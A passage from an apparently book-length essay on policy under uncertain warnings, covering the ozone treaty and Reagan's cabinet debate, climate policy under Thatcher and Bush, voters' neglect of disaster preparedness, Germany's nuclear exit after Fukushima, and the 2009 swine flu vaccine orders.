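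Americans acted on the theory early. According to Sunstein's 2007 article *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, they cut their purchases of aerosol sprays by more than half, and in 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned CFCs from most spray cans. European governments thought the science too speculative for such a ban.

In May 1985 three British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40 percent. They suspected CFCs, but no model had predicted a hole like this. Some researchers thought chlorine was reacting on the icy clouds that form in the polar winter. Others thought winds had begun to lift ozone-poor air from below, or that a peak in solar activity had created nitrogen compounds that destroy ozone. NASA flew aircraft into the hole in August and September 1987 and found that ozone dropped sharply where chlorine compounds rose. It announced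 these results on 30 September, two weeks after governments signed the Montreal Protocol.

Later accounts often date the scientific findings too early. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) treats the cause of the ozone hole as settled in 1985, and Sunstein counts a NASA panel that reported in 1988 among the influences on the 1987 treaty. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote that the delegates deliberately left the hole out of their reasoning because nobody could yet explain it. They relied on models of slow, worldwide thinning. The Domestic Policy Council's *Stratospheric Ozone* (1987), the memorandum from which Reagan made his decision, told him that most scientists expected significant depletion by 2040 without global action. It added that others doubted projections as far as 2165, and that his cabinet disagreed about how reliable the evidence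 was.

### The fight in Reagan's cabinet

When formal talks began in December 1986, the United States wanted to freeze CFCs and eventually cut them by 95 percent. The State Department and the EPA had led the work on this position, which other departments had approved only at staff level. In early 1987 several of these departments tried to reopen it in the Domestic Policy Council, a cabinet committee chaired by the attorney general, Edwin Meese. Donald Hodel, the interior secretary, led the opposition. Paul Gigot, a White House aide on leave from the *Wall Street Journal*, asked whether the government had ever decided that the science justified a cut, and warned that Reagan could end up allied with Germany's Green Party. *Stratospheric Ozone Status* (Bledsoe, 1987) listed delaying all action until scientists knew more as one option. In late May newspapers reported that Hodel had suggested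 hats, sunglasses and sun cream as an alternative to a treaty, and he was ridiculed.

The Council of Economic Advisers, a panel of three economists, was an unlikely ally of the EPA. In talking points for a meeting with Reagan, the Council of Economic Advisers (1987) wrote that environmentalists had too often been like the boy who cried wolf. But one of its members, Thomas Moore, had already compared the costs and benefits of controls in his *Ozone Background Paper* (1987), dated 15 May. He used the EPA's estimate that a freeze and a 20 percent cut would prevent 992,900 deaths from skin cancer among Americans alive then or born by 2075. He valued those lives at $1,328 billion in 1987 dollars, after discounting, and put the cost of the controls at no more than $13 billion. He left out cataracts, non-fatal cancers and damage to crops.

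With a cost of 13 and a benefit of 1,328, the break-even probability is about 1 percent. A minister who gave the EPA's projections only a one-in-twenty chance of being right should still have supported the freeze and the first cut. Moore's figures assume that people would not change their behaviour, so they can also be used to test Hodel's reported suggestion. Hats and sun cream would have had to prevent about 99 percent of the deaths for the controls not to be worth their cost.

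The economic case for a further cut of 30 percent was weaker. Moore estimated that it would save another 78,700 lives, worth $106 billion, and said the ratio of benefits to costs was much smaller, but did not give a figure. If that step also cost $13 billion, its break-even probability would be about 12 percent, and a sceptic could reasonably have refused it.

The committee met on 20 May and could not agree. George Shultz, the secretary of state, wrote to Meese that the question should go to Reagan without delay, and Meese replied that every interested cabinet member should have a say first. They met with Reagan on 18 June. That morning he wrote in his diary that he had to decide, and added, "Right now I don't have the answers."

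Every agency supported a freeze at 1986 levels. For the two cuts, the memorandum listed who wanted what:

| | Automatic, unless two-thirds of the treaty's members vote to stop it | Only if a majority votes for it | No date yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First cut, 20 percent** | State, EPA, Justice, Energy, Health, the environmental council and the trade office; Commerce and Defense, except for one chemical | Interior | White House science office |
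| **Second cut, 30 percent** | State and EPA | Justice, Defense, Energy, Health, the environmental council and the trade office | Commerce, Interior and the White House science office |

Ford had faced a single recommendation on swine flu and a show of hands in its favor. Reagan, by contrast, could see that the freeze was uncontroversial and that only two agencies wanted the second cut to be automatic. He sided with those two, and on 25 June he instructed the delegation to seek both cuts on an automatic basis.

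Nobody has found a record of Reagan's reasons. Benedick credited Shultz's private interventions, and Shultz's deputy wrote to the White House chief of staff, Howard Baker, on the evening of the meeting. The economists' figures probably helped. Some scholars speculate that having a skin cancer removed in 1985 interested Reagan in the subject. He also had less freedom to refuse than the memorandum's options suggest. The Senate had voted 80 to 2 for a strong treaty, and the State Department expected that without one, the courts would force the EPA to restrict American companies alone. A treaty that also bound foreign competitors would cost American industry less.

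### DuPont and Imperial Chemical Industries

DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, called the theory unproven throughout the 1970s. It stopped most of its work on substitutes around 1980, when new regulation began to look unlikely, but in 1986 it supported an international freeze. Sunstein thinks it changed its position partly because of its progress with substitutes, its public image and its modest profits on CFCs. DuPont also expected to do better than foreign companies in a market for replacements, and some Europeans suspected that American producers had already developed them in secret. A manufacturer's support for controls is weak evidence of danger when the manufacturer stands to gain from them, and the same problem arises when AI companies warn about their own products.

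DuPont's self-interest explains only part of the treaty. Reagan went well beyond the freeze that the industry wanted. DuPont did not promise to stop making CFCs altogether until March 1988, after the NASA panel found ozone losses over the Northern Hemisphere as well. Earlier that month, its chairman had told senators that the evidence did not justify stopping.

Britain's main CFC producer, Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), earned foreign currency from exports and had much to lose from a spray-can ban that would have cost the Americans nothing. The British government sided with ICI. Britain, France and Italy led the European countries that wanted to wait and learn more, even though British scientists had discovered the ozone hole. The 50 percent cut agreed at Montreal was a compromise between the American and European proposals.

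Thatcher changed sides over the next year. She had trained as a chemist, and the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *MT's private files for 1988* describes her as consciously looking for new issues that year, as voters grew richer and worried less about the economy. By then aircraft measurements had linked the hole to chlorine, the NASA panel had reported, and ICI had begun to see a market in substitutes. In March 1989 Thatcher opened a London conference on saving the ozone layer, with 118 countries represented. In June 1990 she addressed another London meeting, where the treaty's members agreed to end CFC production by 2000. Learning on Screen's *Thatcher on ozone layer* (1990) records that she pledged $9 million to an action programme.

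Thatcher acted on ozone before the science was certain. In one speech she quoted an article in *The Economist* that compared the state of knowledge to guessing how full a bucket is without knowing its size, its leaks or how fast it is being refilled.

### Thatcher, Bush and the climate

In June 1988, during a severe American drought, the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that he was 99 percent confident the world was warming. On 27 September Thatcher spoke about the climate to the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science. She said that humanity might have "unwittingly begun a massive experiment with the system of this planet itself", as quoted in the International Business Times' *Margaret Thatcher's Green Streak*. Television companies ignored the speech. In it she asked mainly for research and proposed no limit on emissions. In May 1990 she promised to return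 Britain's carbon dioxide emissions to their 1990 level by 2005 if other countries did their share.

At the end of August 1988, while running for president, Bush told an audience in Michigan that people who felt powerless against the greenhouse effect had forgotten "the White House effect". He promised to call a global conference on the environment in his first year in office. The conference took place in April 1990 and dealt mostly with gaps in the science and economics. A leaked note advised American officials to stress the uncertainties.

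Bush's chief of staff, John Sununu, who had a doctorate in engineering, distrusted the climate models and reportedly ran a simplified one on his office computer. Nathaniel Rich, in *Losing Earth* (2019), describes how ministers from more than 60 countries met at Noordwijk in the Netherlands in November 1989 to consider freezing emissions. Sununu sent the president's science adviser with instructions to prevent a commitment, although William Reilly, the head of the EPA, favoured one. Britain went along with the American refusal to commit, fourteen months after Thatcher's speech.

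Sununu also had a scientific document to cite. In 1989 the George C. Marshall Institute, a think tank founded to defend Reagan's missile shield, published a report on the greenhouse problem by Robert Jastrow, William Nierenberg and Frederick Seitz, eminent physicists who did not specialise in climate. They argued that changes in the Sun explained most of the past century's warming and that a weaker Sun in the next century might cancel much of the warming to come. Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway recount in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010) that Nierenberg briefed White House staff on the report. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), through which governments had asked hundreds of scientists to review the evidence, concluded in 1990 that the Sun's variations were too small to have such effects.

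Governments negotiated the Framework Convention on Climate Change in 1991 and 1992. Bush would not promise to attend the signing in Rio de Janeiro until the other countries had dropped binding targets. The treaty said only that it would be desirable for rich countries to return to earlier levels of emissions by the end of the decade. The United States was the first industrialised country to ratify it, and its carbon dioxide emissions rose by 19 percent between 1990 and 2004.

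### Sunstein's explanation

Sunstein argues that the United States treated ozone and climate differently because it expected to gain from the ozone agreement and lose from the climate one. For ozone he uses the EPA's figures, which counted more kinds of harm over a longer period than Moore's did. By those figures, the Montreal Protocol would bring Americans benefits of $3,575 billion at a cost of $21 billion. Making the cuts alone would still have brought benefits of $1,373 billion at the same cost, so the United States had a reason to act whatever other countries did.

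His climate figures are for the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, the first agreement to set binding limits on greenhouse gases. The economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer estimated that it would most likely cost the United States $325 billion and bring Americans benefits of about $12 billion. On those numbers the agreement was a bad bargain for Americans even if the forecasts of warming were certain to be right. The same literature put the worldwide loss from climate change at around $4 trillion, but the protocol would have prevented very little of it, because it exempted developing countries and required rich ones to cut emissions by an average of only about 5 percent. The Senate resolved 95 to 0 against any such agreement before negotiators had finished it, and George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

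The theory also explains why countries switched positions between the two issues. Britain was slow to act on ozone but pressed for action on climate, while the United States did the opposite, so national attitudes to the environment cannot explain the switch. Britain and Germany both accepted an 8 percent cut at Kyoto. Britain's emissions had already fallen 5 percent since 1990, and the collapse of East German industry had already reduced Germany's by 10 percent.

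Kyoto came years after Bush's decisions, so the estimates he could have seen matter more. Alan Manne and Richard Richels calculated in 1990 that cutting American emissions by a fifth would cost between $0.8 trillion and $3.6 trillion over the following century. Nordhaus estimated in 1991 that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cost the United States about a quarter of a percent of its income, or perhaps 1 percent including the effects he could not measure. These figures support Sunstein's account of what Bush's advisers believed, whether or not the advisers were right. Magraw (2008) objects that analysts cannot meaningfully apply cost-benefit analysis to climate change. Nordhaus's 1991 estimate gives the objection some support, because the effects he could not measure might have been three times as large as those he could.

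Grundmann (2012), in *Ozone Histories of Convenience*, disputes the other half of the comparison. He argues that cost-benefit analysis played no decisive part in the ozone treaty, which a coalition of scientists and officials achieved despite Reagan's long resistance. The dates partly support him. The United States proposed a 95 percent cut months before Moore did his calculations, so they cannot have led to the proposal. But Grundmann relies on Benedick's history, and Benedick called the economists' study a "major break" in the cabinet fight. The coalition probably created the policy, and the economists helped it survive Hodel's opposition.

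### Other explanations

In June 1987, Reagan's advisers were still arguing about whether the ozone models were reliable, and nobody had proved what caused the ozone hole. The climate evidence was at a similar stage in 1990, when the IPCC wrote that scientists would probably not detect the greenhouse effect unequivocally in observations for a decade or more. The ozone science was clearer by then, but that does not explain why governments acted on ozone in 1987. It did matter in 1987 that doctors had years of data linking ultraviolet light to skin cancer, which let the EPA estimate how many deaths a loss of ozone would cause. Economists had nothing as firm for a warmer climate.

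The ozone hole gave the public a vivid picture of the danger, and Sunstein thinks it transformed the politics. But it cannot explain why the United States banned most CFC sprays seven years before scientists reported the hole, or why the British government resisted controls on CFCs even after the discovery. Climate change also became vivid to the public in the summer of 1988.

CFCs came from a small industry, in which DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's supply, while nearly every factory, car and power station emits carbon dioxide. This difference is better seen as a reason the ozone remedy was cheap than as a rival to Sunstein's theory. A few companies could replace a few chemicals without anyone giving up refrigeration. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) adds that the remedy was cheap enough for rich countries to pay poorer ones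 to join. The payments helped bring in India and China, which had little to gain directly because skin cancer mainly threatens light-skinned people.

It also mattered who could reach the president. Shultz had the standing to force a decision past Meese, while Reilly had to go through Sununu. But Sununu was probably not the main obstacle to climate targets, because American policy did not change when he left in December 1991. The negotiators removed the targets the following spring, under a new chief of staff. Sununu was also among the opponents in May 1990, when Bush's White House refused to support a fund to help poor countries give up CFCs, yet it gave way within weeks after protests from allies, Congress and American companies. The fund was worth at most $240 million over three years, and the American share was about a quarter. In February 1992, while his negotiators were resisting climate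 targets, Bush brought forward the end of American CFC production to 1995.

Bush accepted a remedy for ozone depletion and rejected one for climate change within a few months, which is the best evidence that the cost of the remedy mattered more than Sununu's role as gatekeeper. Sununu probably affected how seriously the White House took the climate warning and how much it invested in finding cheaper remedies.

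### A treaty that members could tighten

The Montreal Protocol committed governments to limit CFCs in stages, and the later, more expensive stages would take effect unless governments stopped them. It froze CFCs, cut them by 20 percent and then cut them to half of their 1986 level by 1998. Scientists and engineers would review the evidence at least every four years, starting in 1990. Moore had counted on these reviews when he recommended the second cut. He wrote that the cut would come only after a further review, and that estimates of what substitutes cost would be much better by then.

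Hodel's department also wanted reviews, but it wanted the first cut to wait for a majority vote and the second to have no date. A company could then have delayed investing in substitutes in the hope that the cuts never came, whereas under Reagan's rule it had to assume that they were coming. That commitment made the remedy cheaper because it gave companies a market to develop substitutes for. Sunstein reports that the costs were even lower than the EPA had forecast.

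The protocol also let a two-thirds majority of its members tighten the limits on chemicals it already covered, if that majority accounted for at least half of the world's consumption. These decisions bind every member without new ratifications, but adding a new chemical requires them. Members used this procedure in London in 1990 to turn the 50 percent cut into a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. Poorer countries had about ten extra years. Members could not trade CFCs with countries outside the treaty, so staying out meant losing a market.

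The 1992 climate convention set no targets, which was not in itself unusual, since the Vienna Convention of 1985 had set no limits on CFCs either. Countries agreed on CFC limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol, with the support of the United States, the largest consumer. Climate negotiators took five years to agree on emissions limits, which the United States, the largest emitter, refused.

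### Results so far

The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, forecast in *The High Cost Of Cool* that the phase-out would cost refrigeration and air conditioning $44.5 billion to $99.4 billion over ten years. Even the higher figure is less than a tenth of the benefit Moore had estimated for the freeze and the first cut alone.

Chlorine and bromine levels are the best measure of what the treaty has achieved, because weather changes the size of the hole from year to year. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) release *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen by about a third since their peak around 2000, relative to the level before the hole appeared. The 2025 hole was one of the smallest in decades, with a maximum ozone loss of 36.7 million tons,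 compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010 (WMO, 2026). A strong polar vortex, the ring of wind that traps cold air over Antarctica, made the 2026 hole the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. The American ocean and atmosphere agency, NOAA (2026), estimates that the hole would have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger if the chemicals had still been at their 2000 level.

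The most recent full assessment, from 2022, projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The EPA estimates that the treaty will prevent about 2.3 million skin cancer deaths among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. That estimate relies on a model of a world without the treaty, so it can't be checked directly against observation.

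The treaty has also slowed global warming, because CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases. NOAA estimates that it will prevent between 0.5 and 1 degree Celsius of warming by 2100. In 2016 the treaty's members agreed in Kigali to reduce hydrofluorocarbons, which had replaced CFCs. Hydrofluorocarbons do not harm the ozone layer, but they do warm the climate.

The 1987 negotiators exempted chemicals that factories use up in making other products, because they assumed that only about 0.5 percent would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues conclude in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (2026) that these emissions are slowing the recovery. According to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), the delay could be up to a decade, including the effect of space debris. The full text of the next four-yearly assessment is due at the end of 2026,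 and the members can then decide whether to narrow the exemption.

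## Votes and blame: preparation, relief and Germany's nuclear exit

The break-even formula counts a whole country's spending and losses, but a head of government who faces an election also has to consider how voters will react. Taxpayers notice the cost of a precaution at once, but if it works they don't see the loss it averted, which might have fallen in somebody else's term. When a disaster strikes an unprepared country, everyone can see who was in charge. The political scientist Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that politicians worry more about blame than about credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains.

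Electoral incentives discourage preparation in quiet years, an effect researchers have measured in American spending on natural disasters. After a frightening accident, the same incentives can encourage precaution, because voters will blame a leader who lets a known danger continue if it causes harm. This is one explanation for Angela Merkel's decision to close Germany's nuclear reactors after the Fukushima accident of 2011.

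### Relief wins votes

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal disaster spending in nearly all of the 3,141 American counties. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood defences and training for emergency workers. They looked at how each county's vote changed as its spending changed, to allow for lasting differences between counties and for national swings.

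When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there, or roughly one vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no effect distinguishable from chance.

Preparedness spending reduced later damage, and relief spending did not. A 1 percent rise in preparedness spending over two election cycles, about $6.7 million, was associated with about $49 million less damage in the next cycle. Each dollar therefore saved about $7 in four years. The margin of error runs from about $1.60 to $13, but even the lowest value exceeds the dollar spent. Allowing for interest, and for flood walls that wear out, Healy and Malhotra estimate the total saving at about $15 per dollar. They caution that this is an average, and that an additional dollar will save less if governments do the most urgent projects first.

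Federal spending was consistent with these incentives. Between 1985 and 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, put the ratio of relief to preparedness spending at about thirty to one for 1985 to 2010. Counties also got about 1.8 percent more relief for each additional percentage point of the vote that the president's party had won there in the previous election.

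Healy and Malhotra tested several reasons why voters might ignore preparedness. Voters ignored even projects that began and ended within one term, so they were probably not just crediting the work to an earlier president. Short memories also seem an unlikely reason, because spending in the last year before an election had about the same effect as spending over three years. The best clue was that relief won votes only when the money went straight to individuals, and not when it paid for collective work such as clearing a town's debris. Almost all preparedness spending is also collective.

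Relief money does not always protect a government from election losses after it has visibly failed. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, the federal government sent more than $94.8 billion to the Gulf Coast, and the Republicans still lost heavily in 2006 and 2008, though the Iraq war and the financial crisis also hurt them. The hurricane made voters want preparation for a while. In late 2006, 30 percent of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 percent of the city's voters named flood protection as their main concern. The polls asked somewhat different questions, but that probably explains little of the drop.

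### Whether voters dislike prevention or fail to notice it

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the idea that voters care only about relief. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and found that 69 percent wanted the government to put prevention before relief, while 20 percent wanted the reverse. Most Trump voters and most people with little trust in government also chose prevention. A second survey in 2023, when Covid-19 had faded from the news, gave similar results.

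They then asked people to imagine a state governor seeking re-election who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or for relief. Spending on prevention helped the governor 3.3 times as much as spending on relief. The results of real votes are consistent with this, though there are few of them. Between 1990 and 2022, voters approved 9 of the 11 measures devoted to disaster preparedness that state legislatures put on general election ballots, slightly higher than the rate for such referendums overall.

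These findings are compatible with Healy and Malhotra's, because everyone in the survey learned what the governor had spent, which real voters seldom do. Politicians may also misread the public. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* describes research in which legislators assumed that voters preferred relief, while voters valued both about equally. A leader who assumes voters prefer relief has little reason to publicise preparation, so voters may not hear about it.

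The survey is a weaker guide to contested warnings. Gilens and colleagues told people that prevention means spending ahead "to prevent a future disaster", which implies that the disaster is coming and that the money will stop it. A leader whose experts disagree cannot promise either. This wording may have affected the answers, since the experiments on lives saved and lives lost showed how much wording can affect a choice.

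Gailmard and Patty (2019), in *Preventing Prevention*, explain how sensible voters could punish prevention even while wanting more of it. In their mathematical model, voters cannot see a politician's motives. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fifth of leaders profit from public contracts and always spend on prevention, while honest leaders spend only when the danger is real, which is 30 percent of the time. Out of 100 leaders, 20 dishonest and 24 honest ones will spend, so a voter who sees spending should put the chance of dishonesty at 20 in 44, or 45 percent. A leader who spends nothing must be honest, so voters re-elect those who spend nothing. Honest leaders learn this and stop spending even when the danger is real, which makes any remaining spending look more suspicious. Eventually dishonest leaders hold back too, and voters re-elect nearly everyone while knowing that leaders spend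 too little.

In an experiment by Andrews, Delton and Kline (2023), reported in *Who Do You Trust?*, one player knew how much it would cost to prevent a disaster and could exaggerate the figure when asking the others to contribute. The others contributed less when that player could keep the surplus. But Gilens and colleagues found that few people regarded the risk of misspent money as a strong reason to prefer relief to preparation. Distrust probably matters most when the public cannot judge the need for itself, as is usual with a contested warning.

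### Merkel's reversal

Germany's government dropped a risk that voters could easily picture and accepted one that was harder to picture. Gerhard Schröder's government had agreed with the power companies to close the country's reactors, and wrote the agreement into law in 2002. The last reactors would have shut in the early 2020s. Merkel, a physicist who had been the minister responsible for reactor safety in the 1990s, thought this was a mistake. In October 2010 her coalition of Christian Democrats and Free Democrats extended the lives of the 17 remaining reactors by an average of 12 years, with 8 years for the seven oldest and 14 for the other ten.

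On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power that cooled the reactors at Fukushima in Japan, and three of them melted down. On 14 March Merkel suspended the extension of reactor lifetimes for three months. The next day, after meeting the premiers of the states that had reactors, she announced that the seven oldest would shut down for the same period. An eighth, Krümmel, was already out of service. Nobody had found a new defect in any of the eight. In 2013 a court in Hesse ruled that the order to shut the Biblis plant had been unlawful.

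Two commissions were due to report before the moratorium ended, as in a staged commitment, but Merkel had not said what finding would let the reactors restart. On 17 March, before either commission had done any work, she told parliament that Germany needed a measured exit from nuclear power.

The Reactor Safety Commission, a group of engineers and scientists who advise the environment ministry, checked all 17 reactors against the failures at Fukushima. It reported in mid-May that German plants were better protected than Fukushima against flooding and loss of power, and it gave no general reason to close them at once. Its most serious finding was that the operators of four of the oldest reactors could not prove that the buildings would withstand the crash of even a small plane.

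Merkel gave the broader question to a new Ethics Commission of 17 people, including bishops, the sociologist Ulrich Beck and the head of the chemical company BASF, but nobody from the power companies. Some members rejected nuclear power outright because the damage from the worst possible accident has no clear limit. Others wanted to weigh its risks against those of coal, gas and wind. On 30 May they jointly recommended leaving nuclear power within ten years because less dangerous sources could replace it. They acknowledged that Fukushima had changed how people saw the risk of German reactors but not the risk itself.

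The coalition had agreed its own plan in the early hours of that day. On 30 June parliament voted by 513 to 79 to keep the eight idle reactors shut and to close the other nine on fixed dates, the last in 2022.

### Residual risk or votes

German lawyers use the term "residual risk" for the danger that remains after engineers have taken every practicable precaution. Merkel told parliament on 9 June that she had accepted this risk because she was convinced that, by all human judgement, it would not materialise in a technologically advanced country with high safety standards. It had now materialised in Japan. She agreed that Germany would never have a tsunami like Japan's, but she worried about whether anyone could rely on the assumptions and probability calculations behind reactor safety.

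Merkel's argument is stronger than her critics usually allow. If experts in one advanced country had badly underestimated a risk, experts in another might have done the same, much as NASA's managers had with the space shuttle. But the argument calls for raising the estimated probability of an accident, then weighing that risk against the cost of closure. She seems to have moved from treating the risk as zero to treating it as unacceptable, and neither position involves asking how likely an accident must be for closure to be worthwhile.

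The rival explanation is that Merkel wanted votes. Baden-Württemberg, a rich state that her party had governed for 58 years, was to vote on 27 March. Its premier, Stefan Mappus, was a prominent defender of nuclear power. On the day Merkel announced the moratorium, her economics minister, Rainer Brüderle, met leaders of German industry. According to minutes that the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* published three days before the election, he told them that the coming state elections were putting pressure on politicians and that their decisions were therefore not always rational. The industry federation said the minutes were wrong, and its managing director resigned.

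If the moratorium was meant to save Mappus, it failed. The Greens doubled their share to 24.2 percent and formed a government with the Social Democrats, which gave Germany its first Green state premier. Merkel continued the exit after the defeat, so the state election cannot fully explain her decision. A broader electoral explanation fits better, because most Germans had opposed the extension even before Fukushima and the exit deprived the Greens of their best issue before the 2013 national election.

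Other countries' decisions also support the broader version, since governments responded differently to the same accident. Britain's chief nuclear inspector saw no reason to shut reactors there, and Britain and France kept theirs. The Swiss government decided not to replace its reactors, and 94 percent of Italian voters rejected a return to nuclear power in a referendum. These choices followed national opinion more closely than they did engineers' findings. Merkel may still have been sincere, since a leader can be frightened by the same pictures as her voters.

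In Germany, it took three days of television coverage of the Fukushima disaster to undo a law that parliament had passed five months earlier. A danger can also become an election issue without a disaster that voters can picture, as AI did in the United States in November 2026.

### What the exit cost

Germany's reactors had produced electricity with almost no air pollution. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019) used hourly data on power stations to train a computer model of how each plant responds to demand and prices, then estimated what the plants would have done if the closed reactors had kept running. They found that coal-fired stations and imports had replaced most of the lost output. The Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year* reports their estimates that the phase-out raised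 local air pollution by around 12 percent and cost $12.2 billion a year, including $8.7 billion from pollution.

In the version published in 2022, Jarvis and colleagues lowered their estimate of the cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, still mostly from deaths. They concluded that policymakers would have had to significantly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the exit worthwhile.

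By 2011 the world's reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years and had two accidents with very large releases of radiation, Chernobyl and Fukushima. By a rough calculation from that rate, the ten reactors that Germany closed between 2011 and 2017 would together have had about a 1 in 725 chance of such an accident each year if they had stayed open.

| Assumed loss from one accident | Average loss avoided per year | Compared with a cost of €3–8 billion a year |
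|---|---|---|
| **€430 billion**, an estimate by France's nuclear safety institute for a major accident | €0.6 billion | The exit costs at least five times what it saves |
| **€2,200 billion** | €3 billion | The exit breaks even on the lowest cost estimate |
| **€6,000 billion**, a worst-case estimate that Germany's renewable energy association commissioned in 2011 | €8.3 billion | The exit is just worth its cost |

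The exit is worthwhile only if the average accident is about as bad as the worst case, or if German reactors were several times more dangerous than the world average. The Reactor Safety Commission's findings suggest that the reactors were not that much more dangerous.

Defenders of the exit reply that wind and solar power replaced the reactors. Between 2010 and 2017 nuclear power fell from 22 to 12 percent of German electricity, while renewable sources rose from 17 to 33 percent. But if the reactors had kept running, the new wind and solar plants would have replaced coal instead. The defenders' argument holds only if Germany would have built fewer of these plants without the exit. Merkel's 2010 energy plan, which kept the reactors open, had already set a target of 35 percent renewable electricity by 2020, and the 2011 laws kept that target.

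A stronger objection is that some of the oldest reactors would have closed within a few years under Schröder's law anyway, so Merkel's decision cost less when measured against that law than against the 2010 extension. The total also depends on the value Jarvis and colleagues put on each death, which works out at about $8 million in the 2019 figures. A ministry that counted lost years of life instead would get a smaller total, because air pollution mostly kills people who are already old or ill.

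Even far fewer deaths would be hard to justify on these figures, but they would not have hurt Merkel politically, because nobody can tell which hospital patients died as a result of a reactor closure. If Biblis had melted down, voters would have known whom to blame.

### Second thoughts

The exit became harder to defend politically in 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine and cut gas supplies. Merkel's long-time economic adviser, Lars-Hendrik Röller, said in an interview that gas had been the strategy (Pfeffer 2026, *Merkels Wirtschaftsberater erklärt die Energiepolitik der Altkanzlerin*). Her successor, Olaf Scholz, let the last three reactors run until 15 April 2023, three and a half months longer than the law had originally allowed.

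Friedrich Merz's Christian Democrats promised during the 2025 election campaign to examine whether the last reactors could be restarted, but their coalition agreement with the Social Democrats left this out. As chancellor, Merz called the exit a serious strategic mistake in January 2026. Ursula von der Leyen, a member of Merkel's cabinet in 2011 and now president of the European Commission, said much the same in March about Europe's retreat from nuclear power. Jendrischik's *SMR* (2026) reports that the physicist Harald Lesch disputed her claims on economic and technical grounds. Euronews' *Kernenergie* (2026) reported that a group of experts called in November for a new energy policy that included nuclear power.

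Robert Habeck, the Green economics minister when the last reactors closed, had left politics by December 2026, when he conceded that Germany would have had more cheap electricity if they had kept running, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Habeck räumt ein* (2026). Jürgen Trittin, the Green minister who negotiated Schröder's exit, blames high prices on the Merkel years instead in Herrmann's interview *Jürgen Trittin* (2026). Merkel defended her decision in her 2024 memoirs and advised Germany against returning to nuclear power.

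Hindsight affects some of these judgements. Few people in 2011 expected Russia to cut off the gas, so a leader should not take the blame for missing it. Blame for the deaths from coal smoke does not depend on hindsight, because epidemiologists had already measured them by then and the Ethics Commission had the comparison with coal available. The operators have since begun dismantling the reactors and say they do not want to restart them.

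## The costs of a false alarm

False alarms are easier to study when the feared event was expected at a particular time, as a flu epidemic and the millennium bug were. Nobody can know whether a German reactor would have failed if Angela Merkel had left them all running. When a government acts on a warning that proves wrong or much too pessimistic, it spends money, and the measure may injure people. The public and officials may also trust experts less afterwards and respond more slowly to the next warning.

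The financial costs are the best documented, because auditors count them. Researchers have also measured some of the injuries well. The evidence on trust is patchier, and studies of whether false alarms slow later responses have conflicting results.

### Ninety-four million doses

In April 2009 a new strain of swine flu appeared in Mexico and the United States, and on 11 June the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic. Governments had spent several years preparing for a much deadlier bird flu. They had to order vaccine by early summer to have it for the winter, before anyone knew how dangerous the new virus was. The pandemic was less severe than they had feared.

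France's health surveillance institute estimated in May that 8 to 20 million people might fall ill. At two deaths per thousand cases, 16,000 to 40,000 of them would die. The national auditors later could not find the source of that death rate, according to *Rapport d'information* (Milon, 2011), a Senate report on their findings. On 4 July the prime minister, François Fillon, decided to place firm orders for 94 million doses, enough to give about three-quarters of the population two doses each.

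By then the case for so large an order had weakened. On 17 June the head of the health directorate had told the minister that the vaccine would very probably arrive in the middle of the epidemic. It could still protect the people who took it, but would come too late to stop the virus spreading. A catastrophe therefore had to be more likely for the order to break even. Meanwhile, the manufacturers were making governments compete for supplies.

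The French government set up special vaccination centres and left family doctors out until January, when the epidemic was over. Polls in October showed that fewer people wanted this vaccine than the seasonal one, but officials did not change the plan. Only 5.36 million people, 8.5 percent of the population, took the vaccine. The campaign cost €700 million to €760 million, or at least €130 per person vaccinated. France burned about 19.4 million doses, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *L'ÉPRUS détruit ses derniers stocks*.

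Fillon's government cancelled 50 million doses and paid the manufacturers €48.5 million in compensation. That was about €1 a dose, compared with roughly €7.60 for each dose it kept. The auditors thought the government should have cancelled more doses, and earlier. If the contracts had included a right to cancel from the start, the government could have committed to the order in stages. Some measures are easy to reverse without such a clause. The suspension of two AI models in June 2026, for example, ended after 18 days.

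### The British planning figure

Britain already had contracts with two manufacturers, GlaxoSmithKline and Baxter, for up to 132 million doses of pandemic flu vaccine. On 11 May 2009 ministers in Gordon Brown's government decided to buy enough for everyone, before officials had set out the full options. The official review, *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic* (Hine, 2010), did not criticise the choice but found the process poor. The scientific advice on how many people to cover dated from 2007 and concerned bird flu. Nobody asked the government's behavioural scientists how many people would accept the vaccine.

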